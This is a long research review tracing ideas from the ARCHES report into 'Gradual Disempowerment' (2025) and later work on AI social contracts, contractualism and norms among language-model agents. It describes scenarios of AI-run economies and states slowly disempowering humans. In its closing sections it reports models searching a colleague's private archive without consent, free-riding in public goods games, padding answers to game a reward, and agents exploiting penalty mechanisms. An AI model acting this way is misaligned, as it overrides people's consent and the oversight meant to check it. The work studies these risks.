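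Governments and charities could have paid instead, and they sometimes did fund directions that companies mostly ignored. One example is mathematically guaranteed safety, which seeks a formal proof that an AI system's risk stays below a set level. Delaney and colleagues found only two company papers in the broader category that includes it. They trace the idea partly to the pages of ARCHES on formal verification, another of the 29 directions. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government agency, committed £59 million to this approach.

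Research on cooperation also had funding, but far less. Gavin's list gives the Center on Long-Term Risk an income of about £3.4 million for the previous year, FOCAL more than $500,000, and the boundaries project less than $100,000. The Center on Long-Term Risk, the largest of these, wanted to prevent future AI systems from deliberately creating suffering on a vast scale, which it regarded as the worst of all possible problems. Work toward that goal can produce the same theorems about bargaining and commitment as the ARCHES proposals, but the goal gives no reason to study whether a business owner could keep writing her own blog.

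Funders may have received few good proposals. The small totals in the published figures could result from a shortage of either money or applicants.

### Where the authors went

A new research direction usually needs someone to continue the work after the first paper. Critch continued the theory of programs that read each other's code until 2022, then turned to classifying risks, and by 2024 was working on AI in healthcare. Both yearly lists also connect him with the boundaries project, which tried to describe mathematically what separates an agent from its environment, in the hope of capturing one part of morality. This is somewhat relevant to social contracts, since many of their unwritten terms concern what we may do to other people and their property. But the project had only one full-time worker in 2023, Chris Lakin, and one half-time position in 2024.

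David Krueger had a larger group, which Gavin estimated at twelve people in 2023. They studied what goes wrong when a system optimises an imperfect measure of what people want, how models learn goals from rewards, and how neural networks generalise. One of their results concerned how language models weigh different sources. By 2024 the laboratory at Cambridge was inactive, and the 2024 review lists a smaller group under Krueger at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, with papers on steering and interpreting models. Most of this research dealt with one AI system at a time. Krueger returned to the larger question when he co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

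These careers explain only part of the neglect. ARCHES also listed transparency and preference learning, which attracted many researchers without needing Critch or Krueger to lead them, because companies wanted the results and other scientists had already begun the work. Critch and Krueger's absence mattered more for social contract learning and human-compatible equilibria because nobody else had a strong reason to work on them.

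Critch and Krueger anticipated something like this in their preface. They suggested that researchers had written little about human extinction partly because humanity's survival involves so many people, now and in the future, that it is a hard goal for any single researcher to pursue. The difficulty is greatest in the many-to-many category, where even a small experiment requires researchers to take a view on what several parties owe each other.

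### What has changed since agents arrived

A shortage of AI agents no longer limits research. Research institutes and governments have also begun to treat interactions between agents as an ordinary safety topic. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a statement of research priorities published in July 2026, has a section on infrastructure and institutions for AI agents. Its companion report on the risks of agents includes multi-agent stability among the principles for testing and deployment.

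Company incentives have partly changed. As Delaney and colleagues expected, a business that sells agents now has a commercial reason to make sure they can deal with other companies' agents. They also thought that blame might remain difficult to assign. Wider deployment does not make it easier to tell which of several agents caused a loss, and it may well become harder as each transaction involves more agents from more developers.

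Researchers can keep putting the case of one person and one AI system first for as long as they find faults in individual models. Confidence in ordinary institutions is easier to test than it was in 2021, because people can now watch how courts, regulators and markets respond to AI agents. But success with small disputes would not show that this confidence is justified, because Critch was concerned about a change too gradual for any single dispute to reveal.

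These changes help research on social contract learning more than research on human-compatible equilibria. Agents that deal with strangers will break unwritten rules often enough to produce complaints, which researchers can use as data. A group of agents, by contrast, can be stable with no people involved at all, the side effect ARCHES warned about. Researchers who want to study a lasting role for humans still have to devise a test for it and find a funder who does not expect to profit from the answer.

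## The 2025 paper compared with ARCHES

Krueger and five others published *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University in Prague, and Raymond Douglas were the main authors and contributed equally. The other three were Nora Ammann, Deger Turan and David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. In *Position* (2025), a version for the machine-learning conference ICML, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues called for technical research and governance aimed specifically at a slow loss of human influence.

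Most warnings about losing control of AI involve a sudden jump in its abilities or a coordinated betrayal by machines. Kulveit and colleagues argue that ordinary, incremental improvements could be enough. Their argument has six claims:

1. Large societal systems such as economies and governments serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that this will last.
2. People keep these systems serving them in two ways. They do so explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
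3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can worsen failures in the others.
6. If several systems drift together, people may become unable to command resources or influence events, and eventually unable to keep themselves alive.

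### How usefulness protects people

The second claim rests on *implicit alignment*, the degree to which a system serves people because it depends on them. A system can serve people in this way without goodwill. Suppose a government that cares only about revenue considers spending 10 on schools. Better-educated workers would produce 40 more, and at a tax rate of 30 per cent the treasury would collect 12, a gain of 2, so the government would build the schools. If AI did most of the work and schooling added only 10 to output, the treasury would collect 3 and lose 7. Parents might want the schools as much as ever, but the government would have no reason to build them unless voters insisted.

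Kulveit and colleagues apply this reasoning to the economy, culture and states.

| System | Deliberate influence | Influence through usefulness | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Choosing what to buy and where to work | Companies need workers, who earn wages and can refuse harmful tasks | Machines do the work, and fewer people have wages to spend |
| Culture | Choosing what to read, believe and pass on | Ideas spread through human minds, so customs that ruin their followers tend to die out | AI systems produce ideas and pass them on to each other |
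| States | Voting, protesting and going to court | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers | Governments live on taxes from AI profits and automate their offices and security forces |

People's deliberate influence over institutions often depends on those institutions needing their work. Shoppers can influence companies only if they have money, which most people get from work. A protest is more likely to succeed if the soldiers sent to stop it might refuse to fire. Automation could therefore weaken people's influence even if they kept every legal right they have now.

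The closest existing example for states is the *rentier state*, which gets most of its revenue from a resource such as oil. Its rulers need little tax from their citizens, so they have less reason to bargain with them or give them a say. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies could be in the same position.

The comparison with rentier states has limits. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, which suggests that institutions built beforehand can survive a change in where the state gets its money. But even an oil state needs people to run its ministries and fill its army. A state that had automated those jobs too would depend on its citizens less than any rentier state does now, and there is no historical precedent for what would follow.

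### When one repair strains another system

People who lost influence over one system might use another to get it back. If machines replaced most workers, for example, voters could ask the government to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. This would repair the economic damage, but citizens would now depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on them for tax. Citizens would have to rely more on elections to keep the government acting in their interests.

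Elections depend on what people believe. If AI produces most of the news and entertainment, and perhaps much of the companionship, whoever controls that AI could influence how people vote. The government could regulate the media to prevent this, but that would give it more power over culture just as it was becoming less dependent on its citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues expect businesses that profit from replacing people to spend some of their growing wealth on winning over governments and the public. Favourable laws and attitudes would then make those businesses richer still. A remedy that succeeds in one system therefore needs testing for its effects on the others, although the argument doesn't rule out every remedy, and a tax on AI could work for decades.

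### Four kinds of response

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, for example by tracking the share of income that goes to workers. They also propose limiting the influence of AI. Governments could require human oversight of important decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets, or tax AI revenue and use the money to subsidise human participation. Other proposals would strengthen people's influence through faster and more representative democracy, or through AI delegates that represent individuals and keep pace with automated competitors.

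The fourth proposal is a research field called "ecosystem alignment", which would study how a whole society of people, institutions and AI systems could keep serving human interests. "Gradual Disempowerment" acknowledges that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and argues that aligning each AI system with its designer's intentions would not be enough.

Subsidised participation resembles the payment reserved for humans in the worked example on human-compatible equilibria. Both need someone with a reason to fund them. Voters could give the state a reason to pay for subsidised participation, but only as long as the state depended on voters.

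An AI delegate might bargain well for a person it had entirely replaced in negotiations. This could preserve human influence, the subject of the 2025 paper, but fail the condition in Direction 29 that nobody gains by replacing the human. Conversely, a law could guarantee everyone a job but leave them no say in government. The two goals overlap, but a policymaker would sometimes have to choose between them.

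### Did these systems ever serve people?

One objection to the first claim is that economies and governments may never have been well aligned with human interests, since economies have poisoned rivers and governments have started wars while depending completely on people. The argument is compatible with much of this. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that these systems serve people fairly well, and they expect AI to exploit the existing faults. Their argument requires that a society treat people better when it depends on them than when it doesn't, which can be true even if it treats many of them badly.

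Slavery is a harder case for the second claim, because plantation owners depended on the people they enslaved and still treated them atrociously. Dependence protects people mainly when they can withhold something, by striking, resigning or moving away, and many people had to win those freedoms through politics. Implicit alignment is therefore weaker than the claim suggests, but people with nothing left to withhold would not have even this protection.

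Replying to Kulveit's announcement of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Matthew Barnett argued that a peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial ethical point of view. He compared it to the industrial revolution, which reduced the influence of the aristocracy and which hardly anyone now regrets. The analogy leaves out that the aristocrats lost their privileges in a society that still depended on human beings, and that their descendants could take jobs, vote and marry into the new middle class. Barnett's argument also requires that whatever gains power matters morally, as the rising classes did, and this is much less certain for AI systems or automated companies.

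### Advisers, owners and a larger economy

Honest AI advisers might warn people in time, an argument Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman had made about the production web. On this view, anyone could ask a wise and loyal system whether humanity was losing its influence and what to do about it. A defender of the 2025 paper questioned who would be asking, and argued that governments would oversee these systems. An adviser might then confirm the danger but offer only mental health tips, explaining that it couldn't legally suggest anything that would destabilise the government.

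This argument works well against the hope that advice will rescue ordinary citizens. It is less convincing about the leaders Shulman had in mind, who would also get honest advice and could act on it. A warning gives leaders a strong reason to intervene if they expect to lose power along with everyone else, but very little reason if they expect to stay in charge of a state that no longer needs its citizens.

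Even if most people lost influence, some might keep it. Another critic found it plausible that conflict would kill more than half of humanity during a very fast transition to powerful AI, even without misaligned systems, but did not expect this to disempower humans completely. The critic also worried about badly distributed power and about persuasion by AI. On this view, the danger is severe but some humans remain in control, which is a different problem from the one in the sixth claim.

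Owning the machines might keep people safe, but owners need courts and governments to enforce their claims. Interviewing Duvenaud for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin pointed out that the profits would flow back to human owners, who would be richer than ever. Duvenaud thought it a great idea to try to set up protections of this kind. The example of retired people offers some support, since they keep their property and pensions without working, but they live among workers who hope to retire one day and expect the same treatment. Douglas expects that property rights will not hold by default, and complains that the opposite assumption is simply built into many existing models.

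Even if the economy grows faster than the human share of it shrinks, as others hope, people could run short of land. Suppose output grows a hundredfold while the share that goes to people falls from 100 per cent to 2 per cent. People can then buy twice as much as before, but the supply of land hasn't grown. If people and AI-run companies spend the same fraction of their income on land, people end up with 2 per cent of it, far less than they now use for crops alone. Better farming might make up the difference. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that human flourishing requires a substantial share of the world's resources, so a permanent loss of influence could plausibly end in extinction.

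### What ARCHES had already described

Critch and Krueger had described a similar path to extinction in 2020, separately from the 29 directions in ARCHES. They called it "economic displacement of humans", or Type 2b risk. It begins with AI systems gradually replacing workers until non-human entities carry out most trade and consumption. They considered this stage bleak but not yet a threat to human survival.

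The threat comes when autonomous companies replace human institutions altogether. Idealistic people might set up the first ones to make finance, manufacturing or supply chains more efficient or transparent. Later ones could take over mining, oil drilling and forestry and supply the rest with raw materials. If such companies could sustain and expand an economy without people, humanity would lose its "trade leverage", meaning it would have nothing to offer or withhold to influence them.

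Critch and Krueger thought this machine economy might be prepotent, an argument they traced to Alan Turing in 1951. By default, its waste and use of resources would endanger people. To prevent that, the leading companies would have to provide, or at least permit, something like welfare payments and environmental protection, for reasons unrelated to what people produce. Nobody would be responsible for the economy as a whole, so there might be nobody to make sure the companies did this. ARCHES proposes developing coordination mechanisms that keep both humans and human-aligned AI systems economically relevant.

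Trade leverage, as described in ARCHES, is one case of what the 2025 paper calls implicit alignment. In both accounts, people get better treatment because others need something from them, and they lose that treatment when the need ends. ARCHES applies the idea to companies, and the 2025 paper extends it to governments and culture.

Type 2c, "human enfeeblement", concerns people who become physically or mentally weaker because machines help or interfere with them. Weaker decision-makers might then mismanage dangerous technologies inherited from earlier generations. Critch and Krueger wanted agreed measures of abilities such as attention span, literacy and working memory, so that society would notice a decline. The measurements proposed in 2025 would instead detect a loss of influence, such as influence over government, which could occur even in a population that scored very well on every test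 of ability.

ARCHES also contains a small example of the same mechanism outside the economy. Direction 24 is about AI that finds plans on which people with different beliefs can agree. Critch and Krueger mention, without developing the point, that one side effect could be that human beliefs gradually become less accurate. People would have less reason to find out who was right once they no longer had to settle their disagreements to get things done.

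| Idea | ARCHES, 2020 | *Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| An economy that no longer needs people | Type 2b risk | One of the three main systems |
| Harm without a single culprit | Yes, as uncoordinated development | Yes, without coordinated power-seeking |
| Obedient AI systems as an insufficient safeguard | Yes | Yes |
| Culture | Mainly public discussion of AI risk | One of the three main systems |
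| States | Mainly as stakeholders and regulators | Systems that may stop needing their citizens |
| Systems that weaken each other | Economic displacement can lead to enfeeblement | Influence runs in every direction |
| A game in which nobody gains by replacing the human | Direction 29 | Absent |
| AI that learns the terms of a social contract | Direction 27 | Absent |

The two works also define catastrophe differently. Critch and Krueger left out futures in which people survive but do not flourish, whereas the 2025 paper treats the permanent disempowerment of humanity as an existential catastrophe. ARCHES does describe a category that fits gradual disempowerment rather well, in which humanity could prevent its own extinction at every step but never does. Critch and Krueger said this category might be very important but would not be a key focus. Their definition of prepotent AI requires that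 people can't stop it, so a decline that people could stop but don't falls outside most of their analysis.

### Citations and separate origins

In the related-work section of the January paper, Krueger and his co-authors cite ARCHES once, to support a remark that a catastrophe could result from many AI systems interacting with each other and with humans. The remark comes from the overview at the start of ARCHES, not from the pages on economic displacement, where the resemblance is strongest, or from either of the two directions. The paper quotes Critch's later writing at greater length, so his blog posts influenced it more visibly than the 2020 report did.

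Krueger worked on both papers and could easily have carried ideas from the first to the second, but his involvement doesn't show which ones. His posts from the months around the 2025 paper include one on steering language models and another on detecting high-stakes conversations, both about single systems. In June 2025 he announced a workshop on "Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria". The word "equilibria" recalls Direction 29, but it is common in economics and biology, and here it refers to whole civilisations, while the 2020 definition covers one human and one machine.

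Kulveit had reached similar questions by another path. In AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), a podcast interview published eight months before the paper, he discussed *active inference*, a neuroscience theory that the brain both updates its predictions and acts to make them come true. He also discussed hierarchical agency, which his group in Prague studies. The group tries to describe systems of humans and AI mathematically.

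Hierarchical agency is a different starting point from the two-player game in ARCHES. It concerns the relation between a whole and its parts, such as a state and its citizens, which shape each other. Someone who starts there will readily ask what happens when the whole no longer needs some of its parts, even without having read ARCHES.

Outsiders tend to trace the idea to a third source, Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. It describes humanity "going out with a whimper" as AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure and human reasoning can no longer compete. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* presents the 2025 paper as further support for Christiano's prediction. Collins, in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, calls the essay a precursor and also includes Critch and Russell's 2023 taxonomy. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an enthusiastic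 commentary, the writer recalls trying to make a version of the argument for some time with little success. So several people had the general idea before 2025, and at least one of them had published it before ARCHES.

ARCHES's vocabulary may have lasted better than its research directions. In the online debate about the 2025 paper, participants still described an AI system that serves one person as "single-single aligned". They could have learned the term from Critch's posts, which far more of them had probably read than the hundred-page ARCHES report.

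### The projects proposed in May 2025

Douglas published a list of research projects four months after the paper. He thought that a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours, and he promised to comment on the first ten one-page plans he received. He later noted that seven had arrived. Duvenaud, however, called gradual disempowerment "much less shovel-ready as a discipline" than research on AI systems that pretend to be loyal and then turn on people.

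The list shows what one of the main authors wanted others to do next, and how much of it resembles the two ARCHES directions.

| Proposed project | Closest direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction with other AI risks | Neither | Compares scenarios such as coups and misalignment |
| Best versions of the counterarguments | Neither | Clarifies the debate |
| Causes other than competition | Neither | Studies why harmful patterns spread without it |
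| Positive futures to aim for | 29, in its aim | Asks what influence people would have, and whether society could keep to human speed |
| Strength of property rights, currency and norms | 27, in its subject | Asks why people respect them and how they break down |
| Historical parallels | Neither | Studies changes such as the printing press |
| Indicators of disempowerment | Neither | Closer to the measurements proposed for Type 2c |
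| Simulated civilisations | 29, in part | Tests whether groups of AI agents can escape bad equilibria |
| Agency in language models | Neither | Concerns single systems |
| Civilisational alignment | 27, in part | Asks how institutions and citizens should shape each other |
| Technology for better governance | Neither | Uses AI to improve how society runs itself |
| AI that complements people | 29, in its aim | Rewards developers for systems that work well with humans |

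Five of Douglas's twelve proposals resemble a research direction in ARCHES, but none is the same. Douglas did not propose an AI system that infers unwritten terms from how people behave, as social contract learning requires, or a game in which nobody gains by replacing a person.

The project on complementary AI comes closest to a practical test of whether a person is worth keeping. Douglas wanted benchmarks that measure how well people and AI systems perform together, so that developers would compete to improve the result. The team's score alone would not be enough. Suppose a team scores 80 and its AI system scores 75 without the human, so the human adds 5 points. If a new model raises those scores to 83 and 82, the team has improved, but the human adds only 1 point and is easier to do without. A benchmark that also reported how much the human adds would measure something close to what Direction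 29 is about.

Civilisational alignment is the most ambitious item. Douglas summarised the paper's concern as the need to align civilisation before it becomes much more powerful and stops needing us. He thought strengthening democracy would not be enough, because institutions influence what citizens want and people sometimes vote against their own long-term interests. He wanted a "friendly Leviathan", neither too strong nor absent, and a formal theory that could explain, for instance, why the US constitution does not lead to centralised power. "Leviathan" alludes to Thomas Hobbes, a founder of social contract theory, so the subject is related to Direction 27, social contract learning. But Douglas was looking for a good arrangement between citizens and institutions, while social contract learning would teach machines to respect the existing one.

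He expected that people would probably have to wait for aligned early versions of human-level AI to find such a theory, though he thought it worth trying sooner. In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger had advised almost the opposite, urging researchers to work out the technical details before society became unstable.

Douglas also worried that readers would reduce the paper to a warning about competition, and might then conclude that a world government able to regulate competition would solve everything. But technology can hurt people without giving anyone a competitive advantage, as some drugs do by strengthening one drive at the expense of the others. On this point the paper goes further than the production web, in which every step results from competition.

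### The four tests

The signs of influence differ slightly between the two directions.

| Test | Social contract learning | Human-compatible equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Cites the direction | ARCHES cited for another point | ARCHES cited for another point |
| States the same problem | Only in part | Yes, for society as a whole |
| Uses the proposed method | No | No |
| Shares an author with ARCHES | Krueger | Krueger |

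The 2025 paper is best described as having reinvented the idea of human-compatible equilibria. The business owner who gradually hands her blog to a specialist firm is a small case of what Kulveit and colleagues fear for everyone, and they share Critch and Krueger's worry that people will lose first their roles and then their abilities. But they do not build on the 2020 definition, and they look for a solution in taxes, democratic reform and a new theory of societies. Their argument would probably have been nearly the same if Critch and Krueger had never written about Direction 29.

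The 2025 paper has less in common with social contract learning. It describes the bargain between states and citizens as one that holds because each side needs the other. An AI system that learned every unwritten term of that bargain would not restore that mutual need. At most, the two works draw in parallel on a tradition in political thought that is centuries older than either.

Some of ARCHES may have reached the 2025 paper indirectly, through Critch's later writing. He developed the production web partly from the passage on economic displacement in ARCHES, and the 2025 paper quotes what he wrote afterwards. The story of an economy that no longer needs people could have come this way. Critch's posts never took up the definition of an equilibrium that includes a human, so the paper could not have got that from them.

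## Social contracts and institutions, 2025 and 2026

Social contract learning had no formal objective, dataset or measure of success in 2020, and *Gradual Disempowerment* did not provide them. Other groups published work in 2025 and 2026 that comes closer to the original proposal. Some argue about what AI systems ought to learn from human societies, while others ran experiments, mostly on language models that interact only with each other.

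### Working out what people would agree to

*Contractualism* is the view that people who want different things can decide what to do by asking what they would all agree to in a fair negotiation. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) want AI systems to reason this way about everyone a decision affects, including people who don't own the system. They define a contract as an agreement that each party joins without deception, manipulation or coercion, because it expects to do better than under its best alternative.

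An AI system can rarely bring everyone together, so it has to approximate the agreement they would reach. Real people can negotiate, the system can simulate the negotiation, or it can reuse the result of an earlier one. The agreement can cover a single case, the weight each person gives to the others' welfare, or a general rule. Having real people negotiate a single case comes closest to the ideal but takes the most effort. Applying a stored rule takes little effort but goes wrong in situations its makers did not foresee.

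The system should choose the method m that maximises

E[Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu<sub>N</sub>(x) − C(m, x)]

Here x is the arrangement that the method leads to, and Δu₁ is what the first person gains from it compared with not cooperating. C is the burden of using the method, such as computing time or the trouble of asking people, and E is the average over everything the system is unsure about. The mathematician John Nash introduced the product of gains in 1950 as a solution to bargaining problems. It favours arrangements that benefit everyone, because a gain of zero for one person makes the product zero.

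In one of the test cases, an AI assistant manages a project for David and needs an old work email to keep a launch on schedule. An on-time launch would bring the team a $1.2 million bonus pool and secure everyone's jobs for two years. The email is in the private archive of Chloe, a teammate who is travelling and can't be reached. The assistant's information includes the general rule against searching a colleague's archive.

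Suppose, with invented figures, that retrieving the email is worth 10 to David and 8 to Chloe after allowing for her discomfort, so the product is 80. Subtracting 5 for the effort of simulating a negotiation leaves 75. Applying the rule takes less effort, counted as 1, but yields −1 because the assistant leaves the email alone and nobody gains. If the email would save each of them only a few minutes, worth 1 apiece, simulating would yield −4 and the assistant should follow the rule.

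The product depends on the units used to measure each person's gain. If ten people each gain 2, the product is 1,024. If the same gains are recorded in units four times as large, each gain becomes 0.5 and the product falls to about 0.001. Changing the units doesn't affect which arrangement Nash's product ranks first, but it does affect whether the product outweighs a given burden. Levine and colleagues offer the formula as one possible formalisation, and an engineer would have to fix this problem before using it.

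Their experiment used written instructions instead of the formula. They told language models to follow rules, to simulate a negotiation, or to choose between the two and negotiate only if the case was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate. In a fourth prompt, they asked only for a yes or no. In Chloe's case, the model DeepSeek R1 left the archive alone when told to follow rules and when asked for a bare answer. When it simulated a negotiation, it chose to retrieve the email, reasoning that Chloe would consent because she would benefit too. It reached the same answer when it could choose the method, because it judged the case unusual and the stakes high.

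The main test had 120 hard cases like this one, in which breaking a rule benefits everybody, and 120 easy cases, in which it does more harm and helps only the rule-breaker. In one easy case, the assistant could open a file of confidential genetic data to save its director about 15 minutes. Across four models, simulated negotiation was almost always right but produced the most text. Rule-following produced little text but did badly on the hard cases. Letting the model choose between the two methods gave intermediate accuracy and text length, and helped the smallest model, o4-mini, the most.

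The near-perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. Levine and colleagues wrote the answer key themselves, and the correct answer was always to break the rule in hard cases and keep it in easy ones. The negotiation prompt told models to maximise mutual benefit and to ignore earlier assumptions about rights. One of the four models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also helped write the cases. The experiment shows that models can follow a method, but not that people like Chloe would accept the result. The stories also state facts that a real assistant would have to guess, for example that the email contains nothing sensitive.

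The experiment has a further weakness when applied to many people and many AI systems. The negotiation prompt told models to assume that their answer would not necessarily set a precedent, but a company that sells the same assistant to thousands of offices has in effect adopted a policy. If its assistants enter 10,000 private archives and guess the owner's wishes correctly 95 per cent of the time, 500 people will have had their files searched against their will. Levine and colleagues list a method that suits this situation better but did not include it in the experiment. In this method, *universalisation*, the system considers whether the result would be acceptable if everyone acted on the same rule.

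The proposal borrows from a theory of how people make moral judgements. Psychologists commenting on that theory raised problems that also apply to machines. Chandra and Kleiman-Weiner, in *Contractualist moral cognition needs a legalese-of-thought*, ask what a contract is in the mind and suggest representing it as a probabilistic program. ARCHES had suggested the same kind of program as a model of the human in a human-compatible equilibrium. Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, cite research on egocentrism, which limits how well people can simulate a negotiation in their heads. An assistant that works for David might likewise conclude too quickly that Chloe would have agreed.

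Levine and colleagues cite neither ARCHES nor *Gradual Disempowerment*. They do cite co-author Tan Zhi-Xuan's 2022 argument for contractualist alignment, which drew on the multiplicity thesis. They also cite *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), in which Zhi-Xuan and others dispute the idea that aligning an AI system with several people means adding up their preferences. ARCHES is therefore a distant influence at most. The method comes from Nash, moral philosophy and experiments on when people think it is acceptable to break a rule, and it would probably look the same without ARCHES.

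### Contracts with gaps

Nobody can write down everything that an AI system should do. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem using the economics of *incomplete contracts*. It treats the developer or user as a principal who rewards an agent, the language model, for acting in certain ways. A complete contract would set the right reward for every action in every situation. Real contracts leave most situations to custom, incentives and law.

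Training on human ratings shows how a gap opens. Raters compare two answers, and the developer fits a reward r so that the probability of their preferring the first answer is

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

If two answers are equally useful but raters pick the longer one 60 per cent of the time, the fitted reward gives the longer answer a bonus of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. Although nobody intended to reward length, the model can now get a higher reward by padding its answers, a failure that Stańczak and colleagues mention.

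Other gaps concern local customs. When asked for ideas for an evening out, a model may suggest a bar in a region where people disapprove of alcohol or the law forbids it. Stańczak and colleagues say that such a model lacks *normative competence*, the ability to judge what is appropriate in a given setting. They look for remedies in social norms, economic ideas about fair division, contract law, and democratic procedure. They deliberately leave out technical details, so their paper argues for research but doesn't offer a method. They also see the gaps as an opportunity, because if developers can't settle a model's objectives in advance, the people it affects can take part in settling them.

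Gillian Hadfield, a law and economics scholar whose earlier work on incomplete contracts had influenced Zhi-Xuan, is a co-author. She argues more broadly that AI systems must follow living institutions, not a fixed document. Some companies write a list of principles, sometimes called a constitution, and train a model to revise answers that conflict with it. But a country's constitution works because courts, officials and citizens keep deciding what its words mean. A model that has only the text must interpret terms such as "harmful bias" without them. *Reading the Room* (2026), a paper on normative competence in language models, cites a research agenda by Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell that covers both machines' competence and the institutions they would have to understand.

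Hadfield's argument is closer to social contract learning than simulated negotiation is, because Direction 27 was about terms that people and institutions already live by. It also suggests that researchers could measure success by comparing a system's judgements with the relevant institution's decisions. That would work for a court or a panel of moderators, which announce their decisions, but not for Bob in the story of the overpriced widgets, because no institution ever ruled that he should turn down the sale.

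*Institutional AI* (2026) takes the opposite approach and relies only on written terms. It builds on Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom's "grammar" of institutions, which separates strategies, norms and rules. "Drivers let ambulances pass" describes a strategy. Saying that they *must* do so makes it a norm, and adding a penalty makes it a rule. On this view, training gives an AI system only norms, which it may override under pressure, so the framework adds explicit rules that constrain agents while they run. It leaves out conscience, emotion and concern for reputation, which human institutions also rely on, and uses only mechanisms that someone can verify. Outsiders can check such rules easily, but the rules cover only what somebody thought to write down, whereas social contract learning was meant to cover the rest.

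### Aligning the institutions as well

Even an AI system that perfectly understood existing institutions could serve people badly if those institutions serve people badly. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes simultaneously aligning AI systems and institutions with what people value. The "stack" is the series of institutions between a person and the wider economy. For example, someone joins a social network because they want meaningful connection. The platform counts them as a daily active user, advertisers pay for ad impressions, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Each level can do exactly what the next one rewards without giving the person the connection they wanted.

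Edelman and colleagues blame this partly on how engineers represent values. A ranking of preferences records what someone chose but not why, so a person who works late out of ambition looks the same as one who does it under pressure. Written principles can leave too much open to interpretation. If a student asks a model for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to be helpful could justify giving them, refusing, or explaining the concepts instead.

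They propose *thick models of value*, which record more structure. Such a model might distinguish what people care about for its own sake from what they want as a means to something else. It might also link a norm to the community that practises it, or specify what would make one value an improvement on another. They compare these models to grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without determining what anyone should say.

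One practical example is a 2024 method by Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman. A language model interviewed people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants first wanted ChatGPT to tell her not to have one, on the Bible's authority. On reflection, they cared about things like whether she could talk to a trusted mentor with more life experience. Participants then judged whether a person becomes wiser by following one value instead of another in a particular situation. An algorithm combined these judgements into a "moral graph" and picked out the values that the group considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

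This is a working procedure with evidence from real people, which is rare among these proposals. But the evidence is about whether participants found the process fair. Using the graph to choose a model's responses is a separate step, and agreement on values in an interview gives a company no reason to follow them. Edelman and colleagues admit that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

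One of their five applications closely resembles Direction 27. They warn that as AI systems take over human roles, systems that can't recognise norms may strain and eventually break the informal understandings that hold society together. Like Critch and Krueger, they mention self-driving cars. For methods, they point to contractualist reasoning and to Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents, which learned norms from other agents' behaviour.

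They do not cite ARCHES, but they do cite *Gradual Disempowerment*, whose co-author David Duvenaud also worked on their paper, and the 2022 paper by Critch and others on programs that read each other's code. They think language-model agents could commit to values instead of revealing code, because values guide an agent in situations that nobody foresaw. They leave open how to catch an agent that falsely claims to hold a value. By the four tests, they have reinvented the ARCHES problem of social contract learning. They worry about the same damage for much the same reason, but their solution comes from philosophy and earlier research on norms.

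### Groups of language models

Other researchers have tested whether language models keep shared rules when they deal with each other. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents harvest a common resource without knowing how their actions affect their payoffs. They must infer this from the payoffs they receive and from who gets punished. They can also imitate more successful agents, and they propose norms and vote on them. Each agent needs only two calls to a language model per round, which makes experiments with large populations practical. As in social contract learning, the agents must learn from experience, but here they make their own norms.

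*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that language models built to reason at length become free-riders in public goods games, in which players can contribute to a shared fund or benefit from what others put in. If there are four players and the organiser doubles the fund and divides it equally, each unit a player contributes returns two units to the group but only half a unit to that player. Careful reasoning about one's own payoff therefore leads to contributing nothing. Longer reasoning led to mutual benefit in the experiment by Levine and colleagues, where the prompt told models to consider everyone involved, so the amount of reasoning may matter less than whose interests the model reasons about.

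It can also be hard to tell whether a group of language models has norms. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), a study of different ways to punish defectors, Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues note that models' weak arithmetic may keep them from understanding the payoffs. An agent that appears to reject a norm may have miscalculated. Agents can also behave alike without sharing a norm, for instance because they learned from similar text. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) therefore evaluates the mechanism behind the behaviour, using models from several developers. The mechanism matters for a social contract because a habit that happens to match a rule may disappear when circumstances change.

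Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied agents that compete for rewards, such as marketing agents that post misleading content to attract attention. They found that misaligned agents exploited simple mechanisms for detecting and penalising violations to gain an advantage over competitors, without being trained or prompted to do so. Mechanisms designed to prevent this resisted exploitation in three simulated environments with various mixes of agents, and penalised violations at a similar or lower cost than the mechanisms used for comparison.

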